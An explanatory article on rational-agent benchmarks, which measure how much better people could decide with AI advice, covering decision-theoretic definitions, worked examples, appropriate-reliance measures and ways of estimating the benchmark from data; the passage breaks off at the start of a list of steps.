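# Rational-agent benchmarks: measuring how much better people could decide with AI advice

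## The ideal decision-maker and what headroom means

A rational-agent benchmark is the score that an ideal decision-maker would expect on a task, given the same information as the people who do it. No one could get a higher average score from that information. Researchers use these benchmarks to study decisions that people make with AI advice, meaning a prediction or recommendation that a person sees before making the final decision and is free to ignore. For example, a doctor may see a computed risk score before deciding whether to order a biopsy, or a judge may see a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend. The gap between the benchmark and the person's own average score is the headroom, which is how much better the person could do with the same information.

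Without a benchmark, a study's results are hard to interpret. Suppose that people with AI advice get 77% of their cases right. If perfect use of the available information would have given 79%, they are close to the limit, and redesigning the screen or retraining the staff will barely improve their accuracy. If it would have given 95%, they are failing to use much of the information. Comparing 77% with 100% does not help, because case files and predictions are imperfect guides to the truth, and even someone who used them perfectly would make some errors.

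### The parts of a decision problem

The definitions come from statistical decision theory, which treats a decision as a choice among actions whose payoffs depend on something the chooser does not know. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these definitions with an invented experiment in which people look at a weather forecast and decide whether to salt a car park.

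The state is the unknown fact that the payoff depends on, here whether the temperature falls to freezing. The action is either salting the car park or leaving it unsalted. A scoring rule assigns a payoff to each combination of action and state. In this example, it deducts 100 points for not salting when it freezes, 10 for salting when it doesn't, and nothing for the other two combinations.

A signal is anything the decision-maker sees that is correlated with the state. Here it is the forecast, but with AI advice it includes the features of the case, the AI's prediction and the person's own first answer. The forecast low in the experiment is always 5°C, but its standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees with equal probability. A wider spread puts more of the possible temperatures below zero, so the chance of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87% respectively.

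The joint distribution is the probability of every combination of signal and state. One entry is the probability that the forecast has a spread of 5 degrees and the car park then freezes: a quarter of 15.87%, or 3.97%. There are eight such entries. Adding up the four that involve frost gives the prior, the chance of frost for someone who has not seen the forecast, which is 7.96%. The posterior is the chance of frost for someone who has seen it. With θ for the state, v for the signal and π(v, θ) for the joint distribution, Bayes' rule gives it as

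π(θ | v) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′),

where the sum runs over all the possible states θ′. For the widest forecast that means dividing 3.97% by 25%, which gives back the 15.87%.

The rational agent is a hypothetical decision-maker who knows the joint distribution, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected score. Write S(a, θ) for the score of action a in state θ, and E for an average weighted by probability. The quantities are then:

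- Rational baseline: R0 = maxₐ E[S(a, θ)], the agent's expected score when it has only the prior.
- Rational benchmark: R = Eᵥ[ maxₐ E[S(a, θ) | v] ], its expected score when it sees the signal.
- Value of information: R − R0.
- Behavioural score: B = E[S(a, θ)], taken over the actions that real people chose.
- Headroom: R − B.

R0 and R are both averages over all nights, and they differ only in when the agent chooses. For R0 it commits to one action for every night, while for R it chooses again after seeing each forecast. Seeing the forecast can never hurt the agent, since the agent could always ignore it.

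R is a ceiling on the expected score of anyone who knows no more than the agent does. After any given signal, the agent takes the action with the highest expected score, so a person who sees the same signal cannot expect to do better, even if they act differently on different days. This holds for every signal, so it holds on average. A lucky person can still beat R over a short run. Someone who has stepped outside and felt the air has an extra signal, and the calculation has to include it.

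### Working the example by hand

If the chance of frost is p, leaving the car park unsalted has an expected score of −100p, and salting it has an expected score of −10(1 − p). The table gives both scores for each forecast.

| Spread of forecast | Chance of frost | Expected score without salt | Expected score with salt | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 | No salt |
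| 3 degrees | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 | No salt |
| 4 degrees | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 | Salt |
| 5 degrees | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 | Salt |
| Forecast unseen | 7.96% | −7.96 | −9.20 | No salt |

Wu and colleagues put the switching point at a 10% chance of frost, but with the payoffs they print, the two scores are equal at 10/110, or about 9.1%. None of the four forecasts falls between these figures, so the agent makes the same choices either way.

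The bottom row gives the baseline, R0 = −7.96, for an agent who never sees the forecast and never salts. (The journal version of Wu and colleagues' paper misprints this as −7.59 in one line.) An agent who sees the forecast salts on the two riskier kinds of night. R is the average of −0.62, −4.78, −8.94 and −8.41, which is −5.69. The value of information is therefore 2.27 points a night.

Nearly all of that comes from one forecast. Salting saves 7.46 points over doing nothing when the spread is 5 degrees, and 1.62 points when it is 4 degrees. On the other nights, the forecast has no value because it doesn't change what the agent does.

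People making the same decision can be compared with the agent. Someone who salts only when the spread is 5 degrees has a behavioural score of −6.09, which leaves headroom of 0.40 points and captures 82% of the value of information. A more cautious person, who salts on every forecast except the calmest, scores −6.87, with headroom of 1.19 and 48% captured. A third person, who salts every night to be safe, scores −9.20, which is worse than the agent's score without the forecast.

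Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same arithmetic to a physician who decides whether to order a biopsy after seeing a patient's chest X-ray and a model's risk score. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds nothing scores 0, and skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount between the two. The rational agent orders the biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds that fixed amount. With the amount set at 0.5, the researchers used hospital records to estimate the value of the patient information at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. They could therefore know that there was room to improve on the baseline before recruiting any physicians.

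### Why outcomes are the wrong judge

An agent who knew in advance which nights would freeze would never lose a point and would score 0. The benchmark is −5.69. The difference is bad luck that no one relying on the forecast could avoid, so it would be unfair to blame it on anyone's judgement.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of a study in which participants see a weather forecast and decide whether to carry an umbrella. The researcher should judge each decision by whether it maximized the expected score given the forecast. A participant who takes the umbrella hasn't made a mistake just because the simulated day turns out dry, and one who leaves it at home under a dire forecast has decided badly even if it doesn't rain.

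The salting example shows how much the two ways of judging can differ. Suppose a decision counts as right if the person salted and it froze, or did not salt and it did not freeze. Never salting is then right on 92% of nights, while the rational agent is right on 55%. The rational agent salts on many nights that stay above freezing because salting loses ten points, whereas failing to salt before a freeze loses a hundred.

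Percentage correct is itself a scoring rule that treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Under that rule, an agent would never salt, because the chance of frost is always below 50%. The forecast would therefore be worth nothing to it. The value of information depends on both the signal and the scoring rule. This matters for the 77% in the opening example, because if a missed tumour is much worse than a needless biopsy, a benchmark in percentage correct measures the wrong thing.

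Luck also adds noise to experiments, and scoring expected payoffs removes much of it. When a computer draws the weather or a bus's arrival time at random, two participants who make the same choice can receive different payoffs. Averaging the payoff over all possible draws gives both the same score.

Some studies ask people for a probability instead of an action. These studies need a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true belief maximizes the expected score. The standard example is the quadratic rule, which subtracts a penalty of (p − θ)², where p is the stated chance of frost and θ is 1 if it freezes and 0 if it does not. For someone who believes the chance is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. A rule that uses the absolute difference between p and θ as the penalty is not proper. The expected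 penalty is then q + p(1 − 2q), so anyone who thinks the chance of frost is below one half does best to report zero.

Any scoring rule for actions converts into a proper scoring rule for probabilities. The researcher takes the stated probability, finds the action that would be best if that probability were correct, and awards the score for that action. In the salting problem, reports above the threshold earn the payoff for salting, and those below it earn the payoff for not salting. This puts stated beliefs and actual choices on the same scale. However, the converted rule doesn't distinguish between probabilities that lead to the same action, so a person who says 1% and a person who says 8% get the same score.

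### Why a ceiling needs a floor

A study needs R0 as well as headroom to show whether people benefited from the information. An award-winning experiment on bus arrival times shows what can go wrong without R0.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, analysed data from 408 people who decided online when to leave for a bus stop. Each person made up to 40 decisions using one of ten displays of the predicted arrival time. Participants earned coins for each minute spent on their activity before leaving and each minute at their destination, and lost coins for each minute at the stop. The coin rates differed across three scenarios (brunch with friends, a festival, a museum). The best display was a plot of 50 dots, each representing a 1-in-50 chance. People using it made decisions with expected payoffs of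 97% of the optimum, about five percentage points higher than people shown only a single predicted time.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how well a rational agent would do without looking at the display. This agent knows the general pattern of arrivals in the experiment, picks the departure time that best suits that pattern, and uses it on every trial. The first three columns of figures in the table come from Wu and colleagues. The last column shows where a score of 97% falls between this floor and their ceiling.

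| Scenario | R0 (coins) | R (coins) | R0 as a share of R | Value of information captured at 97% of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch | 1,078.7 | 1,171.8 | 92.1% | 62% |
| Festival | 767.5 | 852.0 | 90.1% | 70% |
| Museum | 1,850.2 | 1,919.4 | 96.4% | 17% |

An agent that decides without looking at the information provided already reaches 90% or more of the optimum, and in the museum scenario it comes within a percentage point of the 97% figure. Participants can earn most of the coins with any fairly sensible departure time, because it leaves plenty of paid minutes before and after the bus ride.

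A deeper problem with percentages of an optimum is that they depend on the choice of zero point. If everyone in the salting problem got 100 free points a night, the baseline would become 92.04 and the benchmark 94.31. A person who never looks at the forecast would then reach 97.6% of the optimum, even though the decision is the same. The share of the value of information captured, (B − R0) / (R − R0), would not change, because the free points cancel.

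The reanalysis shows that people did learn something from the bus displays. When Wu and colleagues remodelled the participants' choices, expected payoffs were above the floor for every display in the brunch and festival scenarios, and only the interval plot fell slightly below it in the museum scenario. The exact positions are uncertain, because they could reproduce the original study's payoffs only to within 100 coins, and the whole value of information in these scenarios is between 69 and 93 coins. This discrepancy does little to weaken the criticism of the headline percentage, but it makes any fine ranking of the displays much less reliable, and the two teams' rankings disagree.

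R0 is the highest score anyone can expect without the signal, so a person whose expected score is above R0 must have got something from the signal. Random guessing would be a less informative floor. In the salting problem, a coin toss would score −8.58, but a person can score higher without looking at the forecast by never salting. Scoring above the coin toss therefore doesn't show that the forecast was useful.

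A score below R0 is weaker evidence. Someone who reads the forecasts perfectly but has the payoffs backwards would salt on the two safest kinds of night and not on the two riskiest. That person would score −11.47, far below R0, even though their actions separate risky nights from safe ones exactly as well as the agent's do.

Researchers can calculate both the floor and the ceiling before an experiment starts, because neither depends on how people behave. They can therefore check in advance whether a good display or good advice could make a difference in the task, and whether the pay gives participants a reason to look at it. If R0 and R are nearly equal, the effects will be small whatever the study tests.

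### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians were comparing sources of information by their usefulness for decisions long before AI advice existed. The classic treatment is Blackwell (1951), *Comparison of Experiments*, where an "experiment" means any source of signals about an unknown state. As Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022) summarize the result in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, Blackwell found the conditions under which every rational decision-maker, whatever the payoffs, would do at least as well with one experiment as with another. This happens exactly when the less informative signal is a garbled copy of the better one, meaning that someone could produce it from the better signal by adding noise or discarding detail. Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, later removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

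Garbling explains why some displays in the bus study lost information and others did not. Three of the ten displays were short texts, such as a time with the probability that the bus would come then or later. These lost detail because several different forecasts could produce the same text. For the display that used a 99% probability, the loss was between 4.7% and 7.3% of the value of information. The display with a single predicted time lost nothing, because every forecast in the experiment happened to have a different mean, and a rational agent could work out the full forecast from the mean. No human participant could plausibly have done this. In the salting problem the mean is always 5°C, so a display that gave only the mean would lose all the value of information.

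Blackwell's ranking covers every possible scoring rule at once, so it leaves most pairs of signals unranked, because one signal may be better for a cautious decision and the other for a bold one. A rational-agent benchmark fixes a particular scoring rule, which makes it less general but lets it assign a number to any signal.

The practice of comparing people with an ideal comes from research on perception. In ideal observer analysis, psychologists calculate how well a Bayesian observer could do with the same stimulus as a human subject, and use the result as an upper limit on human performance. Wu and colleagues describe their framework as related to this method. For data visualization, they added the baseline, so that performance can be placed on a scale from the baseline to the upper limit.

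Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) soon extended this approach to AI advice in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They kept R0, R and B and rescaled scores so that the baseline is 0 and the benchmark is 1. Later work uses much the same measure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats the rational agent's score as the highest a person could attain when deciding between their own prediction and a model's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses losses instead of scores and defines the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss compared with the best constant action. In the salting problem, that action was to never salt. With AI advice, the baseline is usually the better of two fixed policies, always following the person or always following the AI.

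## Building the benchmark when a person has AI advice

In the salting problem, the researchers wrote the forecasts and knew everything that participants could see. A physician deciding on a biopsy has usually seen more than the researcher has. She has watched the patient walk in and heard him describe the pain, and little of that reaches the hospital's records. An agent that has only the records has less information than she does, so she could beat its score, and the benchmark would not be an upper limit on her performance.

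Because nobody can write down everything a physician notices, Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework collects her own answer before showing her the AI's, and gives that answer to the rational agent as another signal. Her answer depends on what she noticed, so it gives the agent some of that information. The agent only needs to know how often she is right when she says "biopsy" about a similar case, not why she said it.

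People's first answers also show whether they know anything that the file leaves out. In later work on explanations, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the agent's score from the file alone and then from the file plus these answers. If adding the answers raises the score, people have private information, and the benchmark has to include their answers.

Most studies already collect the initial answer this requires. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 asked for the person's answer first. Asking first also stops participants from copying the AI without looking at the case. But the study then measures people who have already committed to an answer, unlike a radiologist whose screen shows the AI's marks from the start.

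### Choosing whose answer to submit

Guo and colleagues simplify the original decision into one with three roles. A person gives an answer, an AI gives an answer, and a decision-maker submits one of the two. In an experiment, the person who answers is normally also the decision-maker. The rational agent takes over only the decision-maker's role.

| | Original decision | Choice between two answers |
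|---|---|---|
| State | The true answer | The true answer, the person's answer and the AI's answer |
| Action | Any possible answer | Submit the person's answer or the AI's |
| Signal | The case and the AI's advice | The case, the AI's advice and the person's first answer |
| Payoff | Score of the answer given | Score of the answer submitted |

Write y for the true answer, y^H for the person's first answer, y^AI for the AI's answer and v for the whole signal. S is the scoring rule, as before. The definitions are then:

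- Rational baseline: R0 = max{ E[S(y^H, y)], E[S(y^AI, y)] }, the better of always following the person and always following the AI.
- Rational benchmark: R = Eᵥ[ max{ E[S(y^H, y) | v], E[S(y^AI, y) | v] } ], the agent's expected score when it chooses afresh in each case.
- Reliance level: γ = Pr[ a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H ], how often the final answer a is the AI's when the two answers differ.
- Appropriate reliance level: the rational agent's own reliance level.

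A person over-relies on the AI if their reliance level is above the rational agent's and under-relies if it is below. The measure leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree, because it is impossible to tell whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment. Experimenters were already using almost the same measure. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switches to the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues added the rational agent's reliance level as a target to compare it with.

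This baseline is harder to beat than the one in the salting problem, where the agent without a forecast never salted. Anyone who scores above R0 here has beaten both the person alone and the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. R also depends on who gives the first answers, so it will normally rise if experts replace novices, even with the same cases and the same AI. R is the best score possible from choosing between these two advisers, and an ideal reasoner who solved the cases from scratch might score much higher.

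### An example with 100 cases

In this example with invented numbers, a person and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each right answer. They agree on 70 questions, and both are right on 63 of them. They disagree on the other 30, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI displays high confidence in 20 of the disagreements and is right in 16 of them. It displays low confidence in the other 10 and is right in only 3. This example assumes that these counts are the true long-run frequencies and that the case files offer no further help.

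The person alone scores 63 + 4 + 7 = 74, and the AI alone scores 63 + 16 + 3 = 82. R0 is therefore 82.

When the person and the AI disagree, the rational agent uses the AI's confidence to choose between their answers. If the AI is confident, its answer has an 80% chance of being right and the person's has a 20% chance, so the agent submits the AI's. If the AI is unsure, its answer has a 30% chance and the person's has a 70% chance, so the agent submits the person's. The agent scores 63 + 16 + 7 = 86, which is R. It follows the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 67%.

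The value of information is only four points, and all of it comes from the confidence display. Without the display, the agent would know only that the AI is right in 19 out of 30 disagreements, so it would follow the AI every time and score 82.

Someone who scores 84 with AI advice is 16 points short of a perfect score, but their headroom is two points. No one choosing between these two answers with this information could gain the other 14.

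### What is wrong with the usual definition

Most researchers instead define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this definition. Another ten used a 2023 refinement that covers only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's is right, but not both.

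*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses the refinement's two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. On this view, ideal reliance means 100% on both. The table applies these measures to several ways of handling the 30 disagreements in the example.

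| Policy | Score | Reliance level | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the person's answer | 74 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always follow the AI | 82 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Toss a coin (on average) | 78 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the AI only when it is confident (the rational agent) | 86 | 67% | 84% | 64% |
| Know the right answer in advance | 93 | 63% | 100% | 100% |

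The rational agent chooses as well as anyone could with the same information, but it falls well short of the ideal, which would require already knowing the answers. It accepts four wrong answers when the AI is confident and rejects three right answers when the AI is unsure.

The older version of the definition is even stricter. In Raees and Papangelis's classification, a person over-relies if they agree with a wrong AI from the start and keep that answer. A perfect record would then also require correcting the seven shared errors, for a score of 100. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reaches the same maximum score by assuming that people correct the AI every time it errs.

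*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the problem as signal detection, in which people try to tell right advice from wrong. Relative AI reliance is the hit rate, and relative self-reliance is one minus the false-alarm rate. A person who becomes more willing to take advice without getting better at judging it raises their relative AI reliance but lowers their relative self-reliance. To raise both, they have to get better at telling right advice from wrong, and the available signals limit how much they can improve.

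Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call the usual definition of appropriate reliance "outcome-graded" and object that it judges people by luck. Hullman and colleagues make the same objection with their umbrella example. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with the same details and the same AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no lender could have told the applications apart.

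Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate, or "strategy-graded", when a person follows whichever they should expect to do better, themselves or the AI. They leave open what information this expectation should use, and list past accuracy, the details of the case, the AI's recommendation and its explanation as possibilities. In the rational-agent benchmark, the expectation is conditioned on every signal in the decision problem.

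#### The contradiction

The usual definition can also lead researchers to opposite conclusions about the same result. Guo and colleagues point out that when people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, researchers tend to conclude that people relied on the AI too little. But when the researchers sort the errors, they may find that most came from accepting the AI's wrong advice, which is over-reliance.

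The coin-tosser in the example shows how this happens. Their average score is 78, compared with 74 for the person and 82 for the AI. They could gain four points by always following the AI, which suggests under-reliance. But of their 22 errors, on average 12.5 match a wrong answer from the AI, and only 9.5 come from rejecting a right one. By that count the main problem is over-reliance, yet advising the coin-tosser to be more sceptical of all the AI's advice would lower their score.

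In seven of those 12.5 errors, both the person and the AI were wrong from the start. The 2023 refinement would exclude these seven, and the contradiction would disappear here. But it can return if the person follows the AI in 23 of the 30 disagreements, 15 times when it is right and 8 times when it is wrong. They then score 81, still below the AI alone, even though they wrongly accept advice eight times and wrongly reject it four times.

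By Guo and colleagues' definition, the appropriate reliance level is 67%. The coin-tosser under-relies on the AI, at 50%, and the person who scores 81 over-relies, at 77%. That person follows the AI too often but still scores lower than the AI alone, because they also override it in the wrong cases. A score below the AI's therefore doesn't show that someone should follow the AI more.

A reliance level is still not very informative by itself. If the person and the AI were both guessing, every level from 0% to 100% would give the same score, so departing from the agent's level would do no harm. Guo and colleagues therefore measure how much score the person loses, and distinguish the loss due to following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss due to following it in the wrong cases.

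People can also rely on AI well and still get poor results. Fok and Weld describe Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes and are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. Avery ends up with 82% correct and Blake with 55%. These scores equal R on the choose-between-two benchmark, so neither has any headroom. To score higher, Blake needs to get better at the task or have a better AI.

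### Can a person beat the benchmark?

Guo and colleagues state that R is an upper bound on the expected score of anyone in the experiment. For the same reason as in the salting problem, this follows if the final answer is always one of the two answers already given and the decision-maker knows nothing beyond the recorded signals. Otherwise, a person's expected score can exceed R.

One way is through new information. A physician who looks at the scan again may spot a shadow she missed, and her first answer could not have reflected it.

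The person may also have known more than their first answer revealed, because a "yes" is recorded the same way whether they were certain or guessing. In the 100 cases, the person was right in four of the 20 disagreements where the AI was confident. Suppose they were certain of those four answers and hesitant about the other 16. If they kept their answer only when certain and otherwise chose as the agent does, they would score 90, four points above R. The agent could do the same if the person gave a confidence rating with their first answer.

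Even in a yes-or-no task, the best answer can be one that neither party gave. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of patients who have the disease and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the chance of disease only to 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above 50%. Neither the doctor nor the AI alone would ever recommend treatment, so an agent that has to submit one of their recommendations would treat nobody. But a doctor who can also see the AI's flags should treat the patients both have flagged, and would catch 49% of the patients with the disease.

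When a question has more than two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, the most likely answer may be one that neither chose. Suppose a person gives option A a 45% chance, D 40%, B 10% and C 5%, while the AI gives B 45%, D 40%, A 10% and C 5%. The person answers A and the AI answers B. If the four options were equally likely beforehand and the two sets of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the two probabilities for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. D then has a 63% chance of being right, while A and B have 18% each, so an agent that could only choose A or B would usually be wrong.

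#### Numerical estimates

The problem is worst when the answer is a number. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate a quantity, with independent errors that each have mean zero and variance 1. The score is minus the squared error, and nothing else is known about the quantity. Following either estimate scores −1 on average. Seeing both doesn't help an agent that must pick one, because its best guess of the quantity is the midpoint, which is equally far from both estimates. R and R0 are therefore both −1.

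Averaging the two estimates halves the expected loss. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and the expected score is −0.5. The choose-between-two benchmark leaves out this gain and so puts the value of having both estimates at zero.

People do blend numbers in this way. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that people moved on average 38% to 44% of the way from their first forecast to the advice, depending on who gave it. In the example above, a person who always moved 40% of the way would have an error variance of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which is well above R and almost as good as averaging perfectly. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that people often prefer to select one opinion from several, but rarely beat a simple average by doing so.

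The usual definition of appropriate reliance also works poorly for numerical estimates, which are almost never exactly right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) therefore counts switching to a wrong estimate as good reliance if that estimate is closer to the truth than the participant's own.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their two-way choice may not suit continuous answers, but they applied it to an experiment in which people stated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested. They also applied it to an experiment with four-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In both, R is the best score possible from picking one of the two answers, so a person who combined them well could exceed it.

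### Letting the agent combine everything

The remedy is to let the agent give any answer, which is how Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the benchmark in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. The calculation is the same as for R in the salting problem, with the case, the person's first answer and the AI's prediction together as the signal. This benchmark cannot be lower than the choose-between-two benchmark with the same signals, since the agent can still submit one of the two answers. It also fits the account of teamwork in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), in which a human-AI team's prediction can differ from both the person's and the AI's.

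With numerical estimates, the gain from free combination depends on how much the two parties' evidence overlaps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models a person and an AI who each average a set of equally reliable clues, where λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If both estimates have an error variance of 1 and nothing else is known about the quantity, the model's formulas give the best combination an error variance of (1 + λ)/2. This variance is 0.5 when the evidence is separate, as before, and 0.75 when the person already has half of the AI's clues. When the person already has all of them, it is 1, so combining the estimates gains nothing.

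The wider benchmark also has a lower baseline, which is the score from giving the best single answer to every case without consulting either adviser. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the 100 cases, that baseline is 50. The wider benchmark is still 86, provided that shared answers of either kind are usually right, because the agent then has no reason to overturn them. The value of information therefore rises from 4 points to 36. A person who scores 84 is two points below the benchmark on both scales, but has gained half of the available value on the narrow scale and 94% on the wide one, so percentages from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

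The wider benchmark is better for measuring headroom because it allows for everything a person could do with the recorded signals. It still can't include knowledge that nobody recorded, such as a physician's unspoken certainty. The narrow benchmark suits workplaces where staff must either accept a recommendation or keep their own answer. It is also the one that yields an appropriate reliance level, because asking how often the agent follows the AI makes little sense when the best answer is halfway between two estimates.

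### Why explanations don't raise the benchmark

Many systems show an explanation with the AI's prediction, such as a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that affected a risk score. Guo and colleagues prove that adding an explanation does not raise R as long as the agent already has the case and the prediction.

The proof uses Blackwell's idea of garbling. Software produces the explanation from the case and the prediction, so anyone who has both, and knows how the software works, could produce the explanation too. Once the agent has conditioned on the case x and the prediction y^AI, learning the explanation e leaves its beliefs unchanged:

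π(y | x, y^AI, e) = π(y | x, y^AI).

The agent therefore takes the same action and gets the same expected score.

The argument extends to the prediction itself. If the agent has every input that the AI used, the prediction is also a calculation from those inputs and adds no information. The agent knows the joint distribution, so it can already extract everything that an X-ray reveals about the disease. A physician can't do this, so a prediction or a heat map may still help her use information she already has.

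In an experiment that compares several explanations of the same predictions, the benchmark is the same for every group whose first answers are equally good. If one of these groups scores higher, its members made better use of information that all the groups had.

The result depends on the agent having the AI's inputs. In the 100 cases, the confidence display was worth four points because the agent had no useful case details from which to work out the AI's confidence. In a hospital, the AI might use a blood test that is missing from the file on the physician's screen. An explanation that names the abnormal result would then give the agent new information and could raise R.

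## Estimating the benchmark from data

The rational agent knows the joint distribution, but a researcher has only a sample of past cases. The 100-case example assumed that its counts were the true long-run frequencies. In a real experiment they would be estimates, and any error in R carries over to the headroom. If the estimate of R is too high, people seem to waste information that nobody had, and if it is too low, the headroom understates how much they could improve.

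### Counting when signals are few

When the signal has only a few possible values, the 2024 framework of Guo and colleagues estimates R by counting. The researcher sorts the cases by signal, finds the action that would have scored best in each group, and averages the resulting scores. For n cases with signals vᵢ and states θᵢ, the estimate is

R̂ = (1/n) Σᵥ maxₐ Σ S(a, θᵢ),

where the inner sum runs over the cases whose signal is v. The 100 cases form three groups: agreements, disagreements with a confident AI, and disagreements with an unsure AI. The best choices score 63, 16 and 7, which gives 86.

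This estimate tends to be too high because it uses the same cases to choose the best action and to score it. If the person and the AI are equally good when the AI is unsure, one of them will still usually be ahead by luck in any ten disagreements. The leader will have 6.2 right on average, but neither can be expected to get more than 5 right in ten new disagreements. The bias shrinks as the group of cases grows.

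| Disagreements in the group | Average share right for whoever is ahead | Share to expect on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |

In the example, the person was right in seven of these ten cases and the AI in three. If each were equally likely to be right in such cases, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time. R exceeds R0 by four points only because of these ten cases, so a sample of 100 is too small to show that choosing case by case beats always following the AI.

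Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, analyse the same bias in the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. When the score is percentage correct, the Bayes error is 100% minus R. They assume that each case has m labels, drawn independently from its true posterior, and prove that estimating the error by counting labels never overstates it on average. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for cases with one clearly likelier answer, but only in proportion to 1/√m when the answers are about equally likely. For 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, they put the bias at no more than 0.28 percentage points.

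Experiments on AI advice rarely have repeated labels of this kind. Twenty participants may judge the same hotel review, but it has only one true label, so their judgements don't show how often similar reviews are genuine.

### When every case is different

Using fewer signals makes counting easier but can leave too little information for a useful benchmark. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the yes-or-no answers of the person and the AI were not enough, so they added the review's text as a signal. Because texts are almost never identical, nearly every case then forms its own group, so Guo and colleagues estimate R from above and from below.

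The upper estimate treats the sample as the true distribution. In the 100 cases, an agent that treats each case as unique scores 93, because it picks the right answer whenever either party has it. If it could give any answer, not just one of theirs, it would score 100. Someone who knew the answers in advance would get the same scores, so this estimate judges decisions by their outcomes, which is the practice the benchmark was meant to replace.

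The researcher gets the lower estimate by grouping similar cases and telling the agent only which group a case belongs to. Guo and colleagues use k-means, an algorithm that treats each case as a point in space and divides the points into k groups, keeping each point close to its group's centre. Texts must first be converted into numbers. Grouping is a form of garbling, so it can't raise the agent's true score.

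The estimate is reliably low only if the groups are large enough. With too many groups, it rises back towards the upper estimate. Guo and colleagues choose k by cross-validation, finding the best actions on one part of the data and scoring them on another. More groups bring the estimate closer to R, but they also widen the gap between the scores on the two parts. If several participants judged the same case, all of its rows should go into the same part, because otherwise the agent can recognize a case whose answer it has already seen.

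The table shows how the choice of groups affects the 100 cases, and what it implies about a person who scores 84.

| Grouping | Estimated R | Headroom at a score of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Each case unique | 93 | 9 |
| By the AI's confidence | 86 | 2 |
| Confidence ignored | 82 | −2 |

A negative headroom means that the grouping has discarded something the person used, unless the negative value is due to sampling error. No similar sign shows when the headroom is inflated. A large headroom is therefore convincing when it comes from the lower estimate of R, and a small one when it comes from the upper estimate.

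Guo and colleagues used the upper estimate for their main results, then repeated the analysis with grouped signals and report that every conclusion held. However, they contradict themselves on one comparison. In the main text, they say that the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little was smaller when people answered before seeing the advice, but in the appendix they say it was smaller when people saw the advice immediately.

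In their later work on explanations, Guo and colleagues use an algorithm to choose the groups. It might try between 50 and 500 groups of X-rays, reject any grouping whose score falls by 0.01 or more from one half of the data to the other, and keep the best of the rest. That tolerance is small compared with their estimate of 0.12 for the value of the patient information.

They also warn that physicians who see the full X-rays may outperform a benchmark built from groups, and recommend giving participants the coarsened signals too. This makes the comparison fair but changes the task, since physicians in hospitals don't diagnose from a composite of similar patients. For real practice, it is better to treat the grouped benchmark as a lower estimate of achievable performance.

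### Training a model to supply the posterior

Two X-rays can look alike overall and differ in the one shadow that matters, and k-means has no way of knowing which details are important. In their 2025 paper on combining the information of people and AI, Guo and colleagues instead train a model to predict the state. The method has four steps:

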